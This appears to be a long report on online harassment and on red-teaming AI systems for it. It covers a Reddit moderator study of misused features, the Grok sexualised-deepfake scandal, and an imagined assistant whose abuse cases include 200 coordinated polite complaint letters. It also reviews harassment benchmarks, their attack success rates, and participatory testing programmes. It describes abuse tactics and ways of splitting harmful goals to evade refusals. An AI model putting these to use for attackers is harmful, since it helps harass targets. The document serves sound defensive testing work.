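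The most systematic evidence on misused features comes from volunteer moderators on Reddit, a forum site divided into communities. Each community's moderators can remove posts and ban users. In *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment*, Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues (2024) studied two communities where moderators ask each other and Reddit's staff for help. They searched 41,256 threads for terms linked to abuse and found 3,321 matches. They then sampled the matches at random, discarding false hits, until new threads stopped producing new themes. This left 115 threads with 2,740 comments.

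The moderators described 16 features that people misused to harass others. The researchers identified eight abilities that these misuses gave attackers.

| What the misuse achieves | Example from the threads |
|---|---|
| Amplifies the harassment | Sharing someone's post in a hostile community whose members then pile in |
| Silences the target or controls the story | Voting posts down in bulk so that fewer people see them |
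| Exhausts or removes moderators | Filling their queue with false reports; one user sent them the same abusive message 30 times within a minute |
| Delivers abuse by an unusual route | Following a person from an account with an offensive name, which then appears in the notification |
| Hides evidence from moderators and staff | Editing or deleting an abusive post once people have seen it |
| Hides the abuse from the target | Insulting someone, then blocking them so that they can't see the insult or answer it |
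| Hides the attacker | Using a throwaway account |
| Exploits the company's incentives | Buying an award for a target's comment from an account with an offensive name |

Thirteen of the 16 features could make abuse harder to moderate. The award is the worst example. Reddit displayed the buyer's name beside the comment, and moderators could remove an insulting name only by deleting the whole comment, which silenced the target. Some moderators suspected that Reddit would be reluctant to punish a paying customer. The study can't show whether they were right, but Tabassum and colleagues argue that the suspicion itself damages trust.

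Blocking is also on the list, though Reddit's problem was the opposite of Twitter's. In 2013, Twitter's weaker block left targets exposed to hostile retweets. Reddit's strong block let a harasser have the last word, so that everyone else thought the target had no reply. Anyone designing a block button has to consider both cases, and it's hard to see how a general rule such as "give users more control" would settle how strong the block should be.

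Some defences against abuse also hinder moderators. Reddit limited how many reports one person could file, to discourage false reporting, but the limit also slowed down moderators dealing with a surge of abuse. One moderator said a colleague had been banned for reporting people who abused the report button. A weakness that harassers exploit can also be useful to other users. Many moderators believed that Reddit kept only the latest version of an edited post, which would help a harasser destroy evidence but would also help someone remove personal details they regretted sharing.

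Tabassum and colleagues recommend that designers treat anything a user can write or do as a possible route for abuse, much as security engineers distrust anything a user types into a form. That includes usernames, profile pictures and the act of following someone. They also suggest that platforms learn from moderators, who know the misuse well.

Moderators and targets overlap, but they aren't the same group. Many moderators described death threats, doxing and stalking that came with the role, while others reported what had happened to members of their communities. The researchers knew nothing about the moderators' backgrounds, so the study can't show whether those who had been harassed noticed more. People post in support forums when they are stuck, so the 115 threads are good evidence of the range of tricks but poor evidence of how common each one is.

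### Grok and the photographs of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into the social network X. In late December 2025 it gained a feature for altering images and video. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how X users soon found that they could ask it to undress people in photographs. They made millions of sexualised images without consent, mainly of women and girls, and Musk's companies took weeks to get the problem under control.

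The user needed only a picture and a few words. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas, and Computer Weekly reported that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", of whom 81% appeared to be women. That measure covers more than abuse, since some people presumably altered pictures of themselves, but it suggests how people mostly used the feature in its first week.

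Grok fits the pattern in that no one had to break into anything, but it fits the idea of a blind spot much less well. The abuse case takes one line to write, and campaigners had more or less written it by August 2025, when the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked US regulators to investigate Grok's image generator over sexual images made without consent. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) reports that they sued under consumer protection law. According to Harrison Dupré, the states allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. SpaceX answered with a long statement about protecting children, and the claims remain allegations. If they are true, the company did not need harassment targets to warn it about the abuse.

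Abuse cases help a team that hasn't thought of a way its product could be abused, but they do much less when a company knows the risk and releases the product anyway, unless someone outside the company can ask to see the paperwork. British law now gives the regulator Ofcom roughly that power. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) lists, among the questions for Ofcom, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, which is close to asking whether X did its abusability testing.

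X made some changes quickly. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that by 16 January X had said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. But in June, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's own website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which summarised the investigation, added that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

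The law has moved more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) opened on 12 January and was still open on 14 October, by which time Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or needs to enforce the ones it already had.

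Even if nobody needed targets to predict the abuse, they could still have improved the defences. Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing over images of this kind, and Harrison Dupré notes that one girl's abusers started from high school yearbook and homecoming photographs. Such pictures are harmless and often taken by somebody else, so advice to be careful about what you post would not have protected her. Neither would a filter that looked only for famous faces or revealing source photographs.

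### Abuse cases for an imaginary assistant

Suppose a social network plans to add an AI assistant that can summarise any person's public posts and draft letters. A user might use it to catch up on a friend's year or complain to a landlord. The table lists six abuse cases for the assistant. The last column is a judgement based on the campaigns described so far, and nobody has tested it.

| Who abuses it | Aim | Feature used | Harm | Possible defence | Who would probably add the row |
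|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger with a grudge | Find out where someone lives | Summary | Scattered details add up to an address or a daily routine | Leave locations and routines out of summaries | The product team |
| The organiser of a pile-on | Send a lot of abuse quickly | Letters | The person can no longer use their inbox | Refuse threats; limit the number of letters to one recipient | The product team |
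| A former partner whom the person has blocked | Keep watching | Summary | The assistant passes on what the block should keep from him | Apply every block to the assistant as well | **A target** |
| Users of a hostile forum | Keep a story about someone going | Summary | An old post that seems to contradict a new one sets off another round | Decline to search a private person's posts for faults | **A target** |
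| The same forum users | Cost someone their job | Letters | An employer receives forty polite complaints that look independent | Count letters about the same person across accounts | **A target** |
| An impostor | Discredit a community from inside | Both | Real members lose trust in each other | Decline to imitate a community's voice from its members' posts | A member of that community |

In the first two rows, the assistant gives out private facts or produces nasty text. Engineers already test chatbots for both, so a competent product team would probably write these rows in an afternoon.

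The next three rows depend on knowing how harassment continues after the first message. Someone whose harasser has kept watching from new accounts will immediately ask whether the assistant respects a block. The block matters even when the posts are public, because a summary saves the harasser the effort of reading them. An engineer might overlook this and object that a determined man could read the posts anyway, as Twitter's defenders argued in 2013. The row about the hostile forum draws on Kiwi Farms, where new material kept harassment campaigns going. The complaints to an employer resemble those that Luke O'Brien's harassers urged each other to make.

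The impostor row is based on the fake accounts that Shafiqah Hudson recognised because she belonged to the community they imitated. A team could miss this abuse case if it recruited only survivors of harassment campaigns, or if it recruited by group membership but chose the wrong group.

Every defence in the table has a drawback. The fourth row protects only private people because a reporter who looks for contradictions in a minister's old posts is doing legitimate work. But if the rule treated journalists and activists like those in the UN Women survey as public figures, many of the people most likely to need protection would lose it. The team might instead allow searches about someone's official conduct and refuse those about family or health, though many requests would fall in between.

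The attacks in four of the six rows use the summary. By Sindre and Opdahl's reasoning, the team should include the cost of all those defences in the cost of the feature, then decide whether the assistant should still summarise strangers. The team could let people choose whether the assistant may summarise them, and most users would hardly notice the loss.

The forty complaints are the hardest to stop. Each letter might be courteous, and a few might come from people with a real grievance, so reviewers who read one letter at a time would approve all forty. McDermott and Fox's rule about following an abuse case through to the harm is useful here, because the harm happens outside the product, when the letters reach the employer. To see the pattern, the company would have to compare different users' requests, which creates a privacy problem. This row is also awkward to turn into a scored test,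 because no single conversation contains the attack.

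## How does a target's account become a test and a fix?

On most trust and safety teams, a moderator compares each post reported for abuse with the service's rules and escalates anything dangerous or confusing to specialists, who may contact the police or ask a charity for advice. If the same problem keeps coming back, the team asks engineers to change the product.

Some of this carries over easily to AI systems. AI companies also have rules, such as Anthropic's terms of use in 2024, quoted in *AgentHarm* (2024), which didn't allow customers to "Coordinate the harassment or intimidation of an individual or group". They also have specialists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes investigators who disrupt whole operations, use what they learn to strengthen safeguards, and share intelligence with the authorities and other companies. Outside advice carries over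 too. Tech Policy Press' *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (2025) describes a conference workshop where trust and safety staff tested chatbots alongside advocates, academics and regulators.

User reports work poorly for AI assistants, because the target of a damaging letter may not know that an AI helped write it. Companies can also do spot checks, which Ofcom describes as taking random samples of a model's live answers, but the damaging letter would appear as one polite letter among thousands.

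Product changes matter most for coordinated harassment. The Integrity Institute, an association of trust and safety professionals, distinguishes harassment by individuals from "structurally supported" harassment. Blocking tools help against individuals, though they work on only one pair of users at a time. Structurally supported harassment usually means there is a flaw in the platform's design. A target's account of a campaign is largely evidence of this second kind, so it needs to reach the people who design the product.

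### From a nurse's story to a test

Ofcom divides the red teaming of generative AI into four steps: planning the exercise, running it, analysing the results and acting on them. Suppose a nurse tells her story to the company behind the imaginary assistant, which drafts letters and summarises people's posts. Users of a hostile forum decided that she had lied about an injury. Over nine days her hospital received 200 complaints about her, all courteous and worded differently. The hospital has to open a file on each one, and it suspended her after the sixth. She noticed that many of the letters gave the same wrong date for her last change of job, which somebody must have copied from an old profile.

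**Planning.** The team first removes anything that could identify her, such as the town, the hospital and the forum. It may well remove the sixth letter and the wrong date too, since colleagues could recognise her from them and they look incidental. Her knowledge is first at risk here, because the account is reduced to a health worker receiving a lot of complaints, which an engineer could have made up. A careful editor would keep what the details explain: the employer must investigate every complaint, it acted after the first few, and the letters shared a copied mistake.

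In the resulting abuse case, many users each ask the model for one polite complaint about the same person, so that her employer will investigate her.

Identifying the relevant rule is harder. A ban on coordinating harassment applies where a ban on hateful text doesn't, but someone who asked for a single letter may have coordinated nothing and may believe every word of it. If no rule fits, the team should record the gap, though in practice the case may just be dropped. The dataset builders whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed often took their categories of harm from existing datasets and taxonomies, and rarely challenged them. One concentrated on illegal suggestions because these were the "most important and most straightforward". That focus would probably exclude a polite letter to a hospital, which isn't illegal or straightforward to judge.

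The team also needs test scenarios. Ofcom lists ordinary use, deliberate misuse and attempts to get past filters as the common types. The test for the nurse's case needs to include both patients with real complaints, as ordinary users, and forum users who deliberately misuse the system, because a defence that stopped both groups would also cause harm.

**Running the test.** Ofcom costed a fictional exercise in which a social media service tests a chatbot for content about eating disorders. The exercise takes 12 people a total of 143 working days. The one specialist in the harm works 33 of those days, on planning, analysis and the report, but does not take part in the attack phase. An AI specialist and ten technologists carry out that phase, writing the first prompts by hand and using a language model to expand them to 10,000.

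The example is only illustrative, but if real teams work this way, the expert is absent when the test could drift from the account. The variations might get ruder because rude requests are easier to score, and nobody present would know that the real letters were polite.

**Analysing the results.** Raters need guidance on what counts as a failure. Ofcom says many evaluators use a graded scale. ActiveFence, a safety company, has used a five-point scale that separates a proper refusal from an answer that is harmless only because the model misunderstood. Singapore AISI (2026), which tested with its Korean counterpart whether AI agents leak data, recommends detailed criteria when an AI model does the judging. In the nurse's case, raters should read all the letters about one person together, look for shared mistakes and ignore the tone, which most would otherwise consider first.

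For each failure, the team must also record the weakness in the system and its impact. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which sets out the method of Microsoft's AI red team, separates the two and doesn't assume that the user meant harm. That suits the nurse's case, since some of the letter writers may have been sincere. The weakness in her case is that the assistant never compares requests from different accounts, and the impact is that she loses her job for a while. An entry that read "polite complaint, no violation" would leave out both.

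**Acting on the results.** Experts told Ofcom that some firms are so eager to launch that they don't act on the results. One said that a firm is less likely to fix a weakness that appears only after a long conversation, say more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users don't behave like that. This reasoning is hard to apply to a harassment campaign, because two hundred people writing about one nurse is very unusual, but each of them made one short, ordinary request.

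### Two hundred polite letters

If raters judge each of the 200 replies alone, they find no violations, so the attack success rate is 0% even though the hospital receives 200 letters. The table shows how many letters the hospital would receive under different defences, assuming users send every letter the assistant drafts.

| Defence | Letters that reach the hospital |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| A filter for abusive language | 200 |
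| A limit of three letters per account | 200 |
| The assistant refuses half of all requests at random, and each user tries up to three times | about 175 |
| A hold after the tenth letter about one person to one employer, counted across all accounts | 10 |
| The same hold, when users spread themselves evenly over four companies' assistants | 40 |
| The same hold, when the four companies share their counts | 10 |

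The filter doesn't catch the letters because they are all polite, and the limit has no effect because nobody asks for more than one. Random refusals do little, because only one user in eight would get three in a row. Retraining wouldn't help much, because a model that learned to refuse polite complaints would also refuse everyone with a legitimate one.

Counting across accounts and sharing between companies both make a large difference, and both have precedents in work on other kinds of abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links a group the company had disrupted the year before to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed, and says that Anthropic's detailed report made the connection possible. Sharing the names of private people who might be targets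 would be more delicate, because the list itself would be sensitive.

A hold after ten letters would cut the number of letters by 95%, and the company could reasonably call that a success. But it would not have prevented the nurse's suspension, because the hospital acted after six. An engineer who had read only the stripped-down version of her story would have no reason to choose a limit of five letters instead of ten.

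To test a defence like this, a team needs campaigns whose members it already knows. *TeleTwin* (2026) offers a model, although it deals with propaganda on the messaging service Telegram. The researchers inserted fake campaigns into real data. Each fake channel copied the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with posts that pushed the campaign's message. Some campaigns used the distinctive names of invented organisations, while others spread vague rumours with no name that a detector could match. Harassment letters should be easier to match than these rumours, because the letters have to identify the target somehow.

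A team could build harassment campaigns in a similar way and measure four things:

- how many letters get out before the defence reacts
- how many of the participating accounts it identifies
- how many genuine complaints it holds up by mistake
- how many letters the employer would have received if the assistant didn't exist

The last is the hardest to measure, but it matters because some forum users would have written their own letters anyway, and the assistant is responsible only for the extra ones.

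Genuine complaints are a serious difficulty. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. Patients whose clinic cancels their appointments may all write about the same manager in the same week, and may well have encouraged each other.

A test might include 50 fake campaigns and 50 genuine waves of complaints. With the limit now at five letters, the defence might stop 46 of the campaigns and wrongly hold 6 of the genuine waves. Those results would make the defence look more reliable than it is, because genuine waves are surely far more common than campaigns in real life. If there were 100 genuine waves for every campaign, the defence would wrongly hold 12 of them, and more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The company should therefore use the alarm to bring in a human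 reviewer, who could look for signs like the copied date, rather than to block letters automatically.

The team then has to retest repeatedly. Ofcom recommends a new assessment after every major change to a model, and cites a case in which fixes appeared not to work. OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened their chatbots against misinformation in 2023, but five months later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that the chatbots produced false stories just as often. In the nurse's case, a retest should include asking her whether the new limit would have made any difference.

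### What the harassment benchmarks test

Public benchmarks don't yet test this kind of campaign. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, tests AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it has 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including harassment. A request for a polite complaint isn't explicitly malicious, so AgentHarm doesn't cover it. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Tarun, Mandal and colleagues criticise such benchmarks for measuring immediate refusal and missing people who split a harmful goal into steps that seem benign. The same problem arises when a campaign splits the goal among 200 people.

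*Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark closest to the subject, the Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark, which is built from real abusive posts on Instagram and Twitter. One AI agent plays a harasser and another plays the victim for up to ten turns. An AI judge then labels each turn as one of eight categories of harassment or as a refusal.

The researchers tested two models that are now old, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the baseline, they gave the harasser only its role and an abusive goal. The attack success rate was 63.81% for Llama and 39.43% for Gemini. Gemini's rate rose above 80% under each of the additional attacks. The 98.46% that the paper's summary gives for Gemini "without tuning" comes from one of these attacks, not the baseline.

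The models also changed differently as conversations went on. In the conditions that Padhi and colleagues tracked turn by turn, Llama without extra training used insults in about 41% of first turns and about 13% of fifth turns, while Gemini's rate rose from about 48% to 73%. A test that stopped after one message would have made the two models look much more alike than they were.

Insults and general hostility were the most common categories in the results. "Flooding", the category that sounds most like a harassment campaign, hardly appeared, with baseline rates of 0.24% for Llama and zero for Gemini. That is unsurprising with only one harasser and one victim. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether a model will play a bully, but very little about whether it will help a group harass someone.

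Padhi and colleagues based their simulated victim on a theory that victims tend to appease, deflect or withdraw. Some do, but Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett investigated their impostors and organised against them. A target could have told the researchers how else victims respond and how harassers react. Targets might also have helped with the scoring, because the AI judge generally rated the synthetic conversations as less severe than the human raters did.

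### Whether anyone acts on the results

Two interview studies show what happens to findings inside organisations. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed people who do red teaming in China. In the study's 15 formal interviews, eleven participants said testing came after the product was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then a serious finding means expensive rework, and managers may not want to hear about it.

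One tester said his boss had hinted by the fifth day that the "blue team", which defends the system, should win to avoid trouble later. Another worked on weather software and produced fake disaster warnings, which managers at first thought might make good publicity. When the testers then got into the underlying systems and the defenders could not fix the problem, furious managers ordered the testers to stop. An engineer at an online shop said her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on AI safety, so that regulators looked elsewhere.

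These are a few people's memories, and Ren and colleagues don't report how often companies fixed what testers found. In one of the better examples from the studies, staff at a company building an AI therapist arranged for a human counsellor to see test users who showed signs of distress.

Few of the testers used any research on users, and when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, the answers were vague. Some companies brought in users to act as attackers. One recruited especially aggressive users to disrupt its systems, which might teach a team about harassers but not about what harassment does to people.

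The work often fell to staff with little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another organisation the whole red team was four part-time interns. The engineer at the online shop said managers had gradually moved the review of AI-made pornography to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. Only two participants were women, so very few accounts support that finding. Still, if a nurse's story reaches a company through an intern, somebody more senior will have to argue for an expensive change to the product.

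The study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looks at an earlier stage, when test datasets are made. Of their 22 interviewees, 19 tested single messages and only three tested longer conversations. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, and the researchers observed that the question of "risk for whom" often went unaddressed. They recommend testing for "compositional risks", in which actions that are harmless individually cause harm together, as with the 200 letters.

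Their study can't show whether companies act on results, since 15 of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry. Several interviewees cared about what happens after a test. One complained that many attack methods capture only narrow behaviours, and wanted ways to find and fix problems on a larger scale. But a researcher who publishes a dataset usually can't change anyone's product.

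### Why more failures can mean better testing

When a company does listen to a target, its test results may get worse. In the spring, the imaginary company tests 200 replies one at a time and finds no failures. The nurse then joins, and in the autumn the company tests 50 harassment campaigns. All 50 succeed, so each counts as a failure for the assistant. The assistant is as safe as before, but a newspaper could truthfully report that failures had risen from 0 to 50.

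The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) discusses this problem in tests for child sexual exploitation. A higher count of harmful outputs may mean that a company has added new scenarios, tested more thoroughly or become better at detecting failures. The number of attempts also matters, since 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a failure rate of 50%, while 500 in 10 million is 0.005%.

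Even rates can mislead when testing methods differ. Experts who test by hand may find new kinds of attack, but their results generally aren't meant to be statistically representative. Automated tests cover more cases and give better statistics, but may miss an entirely new strategy. The Tech Coalition concludes that neither a change in failure counts nor a comparison between companies means much unless the testing was comparable.

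The Tech Coalition represents technology companies, which would prefer that the public not read high failure counts as a sign of danger. A company whose model had become less safe could make the same excuse. To check, a company can run the same tests on both versions of its model. If the imaginary company repeats the 50 campaigns after its fix and only 4 succeed, the assistant has improved on that test. The company should also repeat the 200 single replies, in case the fix has broken something else, and publish how many genuine complaints the assistant now delays.

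## Which programmes have included affected people, and what part did they play?

No published red-teaming programme seems to have recruited people because they had been through a harassment campaign. AI companies may have consulted survivor groups in private, so someone may have tried this without publishing it. The DeepMind and Korean researchers recruited people by group membership and by experience of a stereotype. Outside academic research, the nearest examples are an exercise for diplomats, workshops for professionals who deal with image abuse, and a plan for survivors of sexual harm to review chatbots' answers.

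A harassment target who joins a programme may know exactly what to test, but this won't help much if the organisers have already written the tests or nobody has to respond to the results. It therefore matters whom each programme recruited, what it let them do and see, and whether they could make anyone act.

### UNESCO's exercise with diplomats

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, ran a red-teaming exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence to mark the International Day for the Elimination of Violence against Women. The testers were senior diplomats and UNESCO staff, who used a platform that let them question an AI model and flag bad answers. Humane Intelligence kept both the participants and the model anonymous.

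*Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) is a playbook based on the exercise, for organisations that want to run their own. It covers two formats. In expert red teaming, a small invited group examines a narrow harm. Public red teaming involves many everyday users and suits diffuse harms, where organisers need a lot of data to see a pattern.

Experts in this scheme don't have to be technical. Chowdhury and colleagues write that expertise "can also come from lived experiences", and that the people most affected by a technology are often best placed to identify its harms. UNESCO's own exercise isn't a clear example of this. Some of the diplomats may well have faced online abuse, but the playbook gives no indication that UNESCO invited anyone for that reason. They were presumably a good audience because they could tell their governments what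 they had seen.

The playbook gives one example test for unintended bias and one for malicious use. In the bias test, participants describe a maths student to the model and ask for an assessment, then ask again with a different name and gender. In the example, David and Chineme have identical records. The model wrote that David had the potential to excel further, and that Chineme had potential for further growth if given opportunities to build confidence and participate. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this wording makes his success sound inevitable and hers conditional.

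That is a fair reading of the two sentences, but they are weak evidence of gender bias. Chineme is a Nigerian name, while David is common in many countries, so the model may have responded to assumed nationality as well as gender. The difference could also be due to chance, since small changes in what a user types can produce drastically different answers, as Kim and colleagues note. If a model mentioned confidence in half of all its assessments, whatever the student's gender, then in a quarter of such pairs the girl's assessment would mention it and the boy's would not. To show bias, a team would need to compare many pairs and find that the phrase appeared more often for girls. Chowdhury and colleagues warn against condemning a whole system over one biased answer, and suggest that independent annotators may need to check what participants flag.

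The malicious-use test comes closer to simulating harassment. Participants play someone who dislikes a journalist and wants the model to write insults about her work in several languages. They then replace her name with a man's to see whether the abuse changes. In the published example, the model supplied the insults. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that the translations would help one person use fake accounts to make it look as if many people were attacking her.

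That is the closest any of these programmes came to testing for coordinated harassment. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, had already described gender-based abuse as the "testbed and origination point" for new methods of harassment, in a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence in an Era of Generative AI* (2023). Even so, the test checks for insults, whereas a journalist who had been through a harassment campaign might have suggested asking the model to write forty polite complaints to her editor.

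In the playbook, participants do the attacking and a first round of judging, while other people choose what to test. Subject-matter experts help design the scenarios and take part in the final evaluation, and the organisers prepare prompts with blanks for participants to fill in. This format lets someone who has never used a chatbot take part, but it also limits participants to variations on somebody else's idea.

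The playbook sensibly recommends a dry run, step-by-step instructions and roughly one helper for every 20 participants. It also calls mental health resources "crucial" when the material may be distressing, but doesn't specify what they should be.

It also tells organisers to report their findings to the model's owner and check after six months or a year whether the owner has used them. Chowdhury and colleagues don't report how many people took part in UNESCO's exercise, how often the model failed, or whether its owner changed anything. The exercise shows that non-specialists can run these tests, but not whether diplomats found more than engineers would have, or whether any woman journalist is safer as a result.

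### Workshops on intimate image abuse

Humane Intelligence has also worked on intimate image abuse with two British government departments. Its review, *Digital violence, real world harm*, which the government published in July 2025, covers tools and strategies to prevent the abuse and support survivors. The subtitle calls the tools "survivor-centric", meaning built around the needs of the person who was abused.

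Humane Intelligence held workshops in Nigeria and Colombia with 40 participants. Skeadas (2026), in *Generative AI fuels alarming surge in intimate image abuse*, lists them as policymakers, police, psychosocial support professionals, digital safety experts, regulators and people from civil society groups. The list doesn't include survivors as a group. Participants were there because of their jobs, though a few may also have been survivors. In a global survey that Skeadas cites, 7% of respondents had experienced intimate image abuse, which would be about three people in a group of 40.

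The workshops were not red teaming, but they produced knowledge that a red team could use:

- Survivors are often uncomfortable with fully automated help, because they want human contact in a crisis.
- A survivor may share a phone with the person who is abusing her, so asking for help can put her at risk.
- Disappearing messages make it hard to keep evidence.
- Some survivors don't recognise what happened as abuse, because they have come to see online violence as normal.

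The shared phone is the best example of a risk an engineer might overlook. Someone testing a support chatbot would check whether its advice was correct, but might not ask what happens if the abuser reads the conversation on the phone an hour later. The example came from a workshop of professionals and would make a good abuse case.

Skeadas also cites a survey on what happens when survivors report images to platforms. More than half heard nothing further, and half of those who got a response were told that the images broke no rule. Shafiqah Hudson had a similar experience with Twitter's support staff in 2014. People with this history have good reason to ask what a company will do with their findings before they agree to help it.

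### Our Wave's plan for survivors to judge chatbots

Our Wave is an American nonprofit that runs an online community for survivors of sexual harm. *Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026) describes the nonprofit's plan to create a benchmark for how chatbots answer survivors. In June 2026 the benchmark was in the "early stages" of design, and Our Wave had no results to report. It was talking to academic researchers and organisations that serve survivors.

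Everything else is a proposal. Our Wave is considering testing four chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It would test how they respond to a crisis, whether they treat survivors of different backgrounds equally well, and what they do when someone hasn't yet named what happened to them. Reviewers would score the answers for accuracy, safety, trauma-informed language and four other qualities. Survivors would be among the reviewers, because automated scoring misses how survivors phrase questions and interpret the answers.

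Some evidence supports that last point. Sachiko Kita, who directs a trauma research institute in Japan, built an AI tool to classify how far survivors had recovered and ran it on interviews with 17 people. Its classifications agreed poorly with those of trained human interviewers. If someone described overwhelming distress but ended on a single hopeful sentence, the tool tended to place them in a more recovered state. The sample was small, and Kita compared the tool with trained interviewers, not with the survivors' own views. Still, the AI judge in the harassment benchmark by Padhi and colleagues erred in the same direction. If AI judges often underestimate distress, a company that relies on them will overestimate how safe its model is.

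Our Wave's plan comes closer than UNESCO's exercise to giving survivors a substantive role, but its benchmark would test for a different kind of harm. In the benchmark, the user is a survivor who asks a chatbot for help and may get a bad answer, whereas in a harassment campaign the user is the attacker. A chatbot could answer every survivor kindly and accurately and still write letters for a hostile forum. The plan is also for survivors of sexual violence, some of whom will have faced coordinated harassment, though many will not.

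Another project has got further, but with specialists. Moira Whelan and Jesper Frant of Our Secure Future built a benchmark on Women, Peace and Security, an international agenda on women's part in preventing and ending conflicts. Their guest essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, *AI Models Know What Women, Peace and Security Is* (2026), describes the benchmark. They used that group's platform, which is meant to turn experts' knowledge into criteria for scoring models.

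This approach might suit harassment targets well. A target could help write the criteria once, and other people could then apply them to thousands of answers that the target would never have to read. But the criteria may leave out things the target would notice only on seeing a particular answer.

### The access that professional evaluators get

Two leading AI companies gave outsiders access in the autumn of 2026, though these were professional evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had access much like that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

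OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI's arrangement covers more organisations than Anthropic's, which seems to go deeper with one evaluator. Which arrangement reveals more will depend on how narrow the agreed scopes are and how often the companies redact.

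All four organisations are technical, and none represents people who have been harassed. The evaluators have plenty of other dangers to look for, but their access would matter a great deal in a case like the nurse's. An evaluator working inside the company could at least ask whether it would notice the two hundred letters, while a volunteer at a public event sees only one conversation at a time.

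To combine the two, targets could write the abuse cases and an evaluator with access could run the tests. The targets would not need to see other users' private conversations. The evaluator could tell them whether the defence worked, and would have some right to publish the result.

| Programme | Who takes part | Their job | What they can see | What influence they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's exercise | Senior diplomats and UNESCO staff | Attacking, and flagging bad answers | Answers from an anonymous model | The organisers can pass on the findings |
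| Humane Intelligence's workshops | 40 professionals in Nigeria and Colombia | Describing problems that could help a team choose tests | Their own casework, but no tested model | Recommendations to companies and governments |
| Our Wave's benchmark (proposed) | Survivors of sexual harm, among others | Judging | Answers from four public chatbots | Publication and direct approaches to the companies |
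| Our Secure Future's benchmark | Specialists in women, peace and security | Setting criteria for judging | Models' answers | A public leaderboard |
| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | Six professional evaluators | Probably all three jobs | Much of what employees see | Reports that Anthropic can't veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Four technical organisations | Whatever the agreed scope allows | Whatever the agreed scope allows | Independent reports, with possible redactions and delays |

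Nobody listed in the table can force a company to change its product. The evaluators come closest, because they know enough to contradict the company in public. Our Wave's survivors could also publish, but only about publicly available chatbots, and they wouldn't know what the company had tried or why those attempts had failed.

### Is public red teaming just for show?

Feffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier red-teaming exercises and research. They found that the purpose was often vague, and that red teams differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what decisions followed. They accept that red teaming can be valuable, but argue that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", which means visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. Because the term is used so loosely, a company can truthfully say it has red-teamed a model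 after almost any kind of test.

Their criticism covers red teaming in general, including work that companies do privately. In a 2025 report for the research institute Data & Society, Singh and colleagues make an objection more specific to public events, which is that these bring people in only after a company has built the system. By then, the company has decided on the product's purpose and features, and probably its release date. A participant can show that a feature is dangerous but is in a poor position to ask why the company needs it.

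UNESCO's exercise is open to both criticisms. Because the tested model was anonymous, a journalist who reads the playbook can't tell whose model produced the insults. She therefore can't avoid it, complain to its developer or check a year later whether it has improved. Developers may be more willing to cooperate if nobody names them, so such an event may not be possible without anonymity. But anonymity means that developers can only be pressed in private, and the playbook doesn't record whether that worked.

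Chowdhury and colleagues mention a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 that produced 17,469 conversations containing 164,208 messages, or about nine messages each. That much data can reveal patterns that a small group would miss, but a company that hasn't promised to act on the results can ignore them as easily as it could ignore a small group's.

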